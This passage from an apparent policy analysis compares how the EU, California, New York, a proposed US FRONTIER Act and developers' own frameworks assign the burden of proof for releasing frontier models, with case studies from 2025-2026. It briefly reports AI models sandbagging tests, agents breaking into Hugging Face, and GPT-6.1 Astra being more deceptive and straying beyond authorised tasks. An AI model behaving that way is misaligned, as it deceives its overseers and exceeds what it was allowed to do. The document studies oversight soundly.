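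The Commission largely bears the burden of justifying an intervention. It can test a model itself, and it can demand extra safeguards if that evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. It has had these powers since August 2026. A test that failed to rule out danger would probably not amount to a substantiated concern, although the phrase is open to interpretation.

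Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice. A developer that signs the code promises to release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must guard against weak elicitation and sandbagging in its tests, and usually must bring in outside evaluators. Its report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the developer has allowed, and under what conditions the reasoning would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues checked three company reports in 2025 and could not find those conditions in any of them.

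But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. After a clean result in the running example, a developer that accepts a 10% risk could release the model and one that accepts only 5% could not, and both would be following the code. The Commission's AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it.

The code also covers models that a company uses for its own research. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must describe this use, but that neither the code nor California's law specifies what developers should disclose about it.

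### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally.

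No test result prevents a release under this law. A developer could report that it could not rule out a catastrophe and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed that. If the developer reported a clean result that turned out to be wrong, the state's attorney general would have to show that the statement was false or misleading. Even then, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

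SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the billions needed to deter lying in the earlier audit example. The law probably works more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through fines.

The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It defines reportable incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out some behaviour during evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal and colleagues. A regulator that relied on these reports could therefore miss a test that went badly wrong.

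New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide how much risk is reasonable when the tests are uncertain. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

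### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a federal system of outside checks. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless Congress passes it first.

Its duties increase with the size of the company.

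| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

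(The money thresholds cover a three-year period.)

The verifier has to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This is close to the comparison that gives the approval threshold, but the bill doesn't set a value for L, the relative harm of a dangerous release, so two verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same test result.

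The verifier must describe its methods and anything that limited its work, such as poor access, but it does not have to give the error rates of its tests. The government can take away its licence if a model it has cleared turns out to lack adequate protections. The bill sets no comparable penalty for needless warnings, which would encourage verifiers to be cautious. But developers choose and pay their own verifiers, which would encourage verifiers to please the developers.

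An unfavourable verdict would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the fixes were adequate. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to report, but not one that releases a model against its verifier's advice. If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

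The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, internal use or development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

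The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so the Secretary would not have to prove that a model was going to cause a disaster. But the Secretary would need some evidence that the risk exists. A regulator with a 20% prior on danger and no test result would have little evidence to present at a hearing. A clean result from a test that misses a fifth of dangerous models would weaken the case further. So when a test cannot rule out danger, the release would normally go ahead.

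A provisional order could at least allow time for more tests. At METR's usual pace, 45 days would be enough for a few rounds. If those rounds were inconclusive too, the order would lapse, and the Secretary could issue another only if the facts had materially changed.

The bill's emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

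### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to have more power than this. In June 2026, he argued for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them publicly.

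*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes many of the details. Companies would assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then test it. The government could block a release or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

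For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. To slow the whole industry, he favours blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, rather than capping computing power (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

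The two blocking powers would divide the burden of proof differently. To block a model for posing an unacceptable risk, the government would presumably have to show the risk. Under the capability thresholds, it would have to show only that the model had reached a threshold, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The second arrangement suits the evidence better, because tests can show that a capability is present much more reliably than that it is absent.

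OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a related proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how capable AI can become, and they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. This also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role and no means of enforcement. Without those, the laboratories would decide for themselves whether their proof was sufficient.

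David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that compliance has fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but start-ups can't, and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

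Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms. But a company that trains a frontier model from scratch has already spent so much that a few weeks of testing would add fairly little to its costs. The objection is stronger for a small firm that adapts another company's frontier model. The FRONTIER Act could burden such a firm because it counts the original training when it measures a modified model's computing power, which on a literal reading might bring the firm under the lightest tier. But the Act limits that burden by reserving licensed verifiers for companies with billions in revenue.

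Exempting small firms also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A rule motivated by self-interest may still be good. Congress could write the thresholds and procedures itself rather than leave them to Anthropic, and could ask smaller developers what the tests would cost them.

By early December, none of this had become law. The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. So companies mostly applied their own rules in the release decisions of 2025 and 2026.

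### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its scaling policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

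One important piece of evidence was an uplift trial described in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
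|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. It warned that these figures were rough. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so taken at face value, the trial result put the risk in the acceptable range.

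The groups were much too small to support that reading. If the margins in the table are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins, it is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals extend well past 2.8. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

The trial could not have reached the upper line, the result that Anthropic associated with significant risk. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4. Measuring the difference in percentage points, or setting a harder task on which the internet group scored lower, would have avoided this limit.

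Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone arguing for weaker safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous biological requests and tightened security around the model's weights. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 on the same day with its ordinary safeguards.

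Later evidence has not settled whether the precaution was necessary. That summer's laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a benefit to novices. Also, someone who can write a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI rates a model High in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but would treat the agent as High as a precaution.

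The agent was the first OpenAI release to get this rating. OpenAI released it with the corresponding safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and automated monitoring of conversations about biology. Under the framework, a group of internal safety experts advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

OpenAI described the precaution as its own choice, whereas Anthropic's policy already specified what to do when the company could not rule out danger. An outsider could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy and the trial, but to predict OpenAI's they would also have had to guess how cautious the company felt.

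Both companies could release a model with safeguards, an option between refusal and ordinary release. In the running example, suppose that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model and that adding them to a safe model causes a twentieth of the loss that refusing it would. With L at 19, releasing the model with safeguards is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.3% and 33%. That chance is 20% for an untested model and 5.3% for one with a clean result, so only a flag would change the decision. An inconclusive test matters much less when a developer has effective safeguards that cause little loss.

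But the developer then needs good evidence that the safeguards work, and that evidence comes from more tests, which have errors of their own. Safeguards against outside misuse also do little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this second kind of risk in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

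The tests had flagged this model, whereas the biology results in the two earlier cases were ambiguous. OpenAI also responded more drastically, holding the model back instead of adding safeguards. The flag could have been a false alarm, and the news reports don't include the error rates needed to say how likely that was. OpenAI made the decision itself, by its own standards.

Holding back the model may not have done much harm. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for an upgrade. When a developer releases models this often, refusing a safe one does less damage, which raises L and justifies a stricter threshold. The developer still has to make sure that the next model fixes the problem and hasn't merely learned to pass the tests.

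### A threshold met on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had reached its danger threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Under its policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

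Anthropic's August report and METR's assessment, which came out five days before the filing, had left it unclear whether the acceleration had reached a factor of two. Because the rule included the word "expect", the company did not have to argue about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, as it would have under a rule based only on observation.

Acting on a forecast also avoids the detection delay that Bova and colleagues described. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast slower progress. Anthropic's forecast went against its immediate interest, which makes it more believable.

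At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to improve future ones. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic presented these as voluntary steps towards Amodei's proposed law, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days proposed for all companies. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which is one of the better arguments for a legal rule.

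### Who had to prove what

In all four cases the company, not a public body, chose the standard, judged the evidence and decided what to do, though government testers can advise a developer. For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, each company was unsure and chose more safeguards. For the acceleration threshold, the company accepted a forecast as enough. These standards are stricter than the legal ones, under which a government generally has to produce evidence of danger to stop a model.

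But companies can change their own rules. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as identifying the change. They left out weakenings more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%).

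These figures count every commitment equally, and some of the weakened ones may have been unworkable. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, with no independent human coder. The direction of the changes is still a problem for a regulator that relies on a framework, because a developer whose model might fail an upcoming test could loosen the commitment first.

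Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy that shows every change to its scaling policy. Zhu checked the copy for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes among 61 commitments. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has a list of changes covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

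California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of the changes, because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed. This improvement would take developers little work, since they already have both versions.

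The largest change to Anthropic's policy came in version 3, introduced in February 2026 and amended since, which dropped the commitment to stop training more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on regular risk reports. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that this ambiguity had made it hard to persuade others to act. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That would require Anthropic to be convinced of the danger, whereas in May 2025 it acted because it could not rule the danger out.
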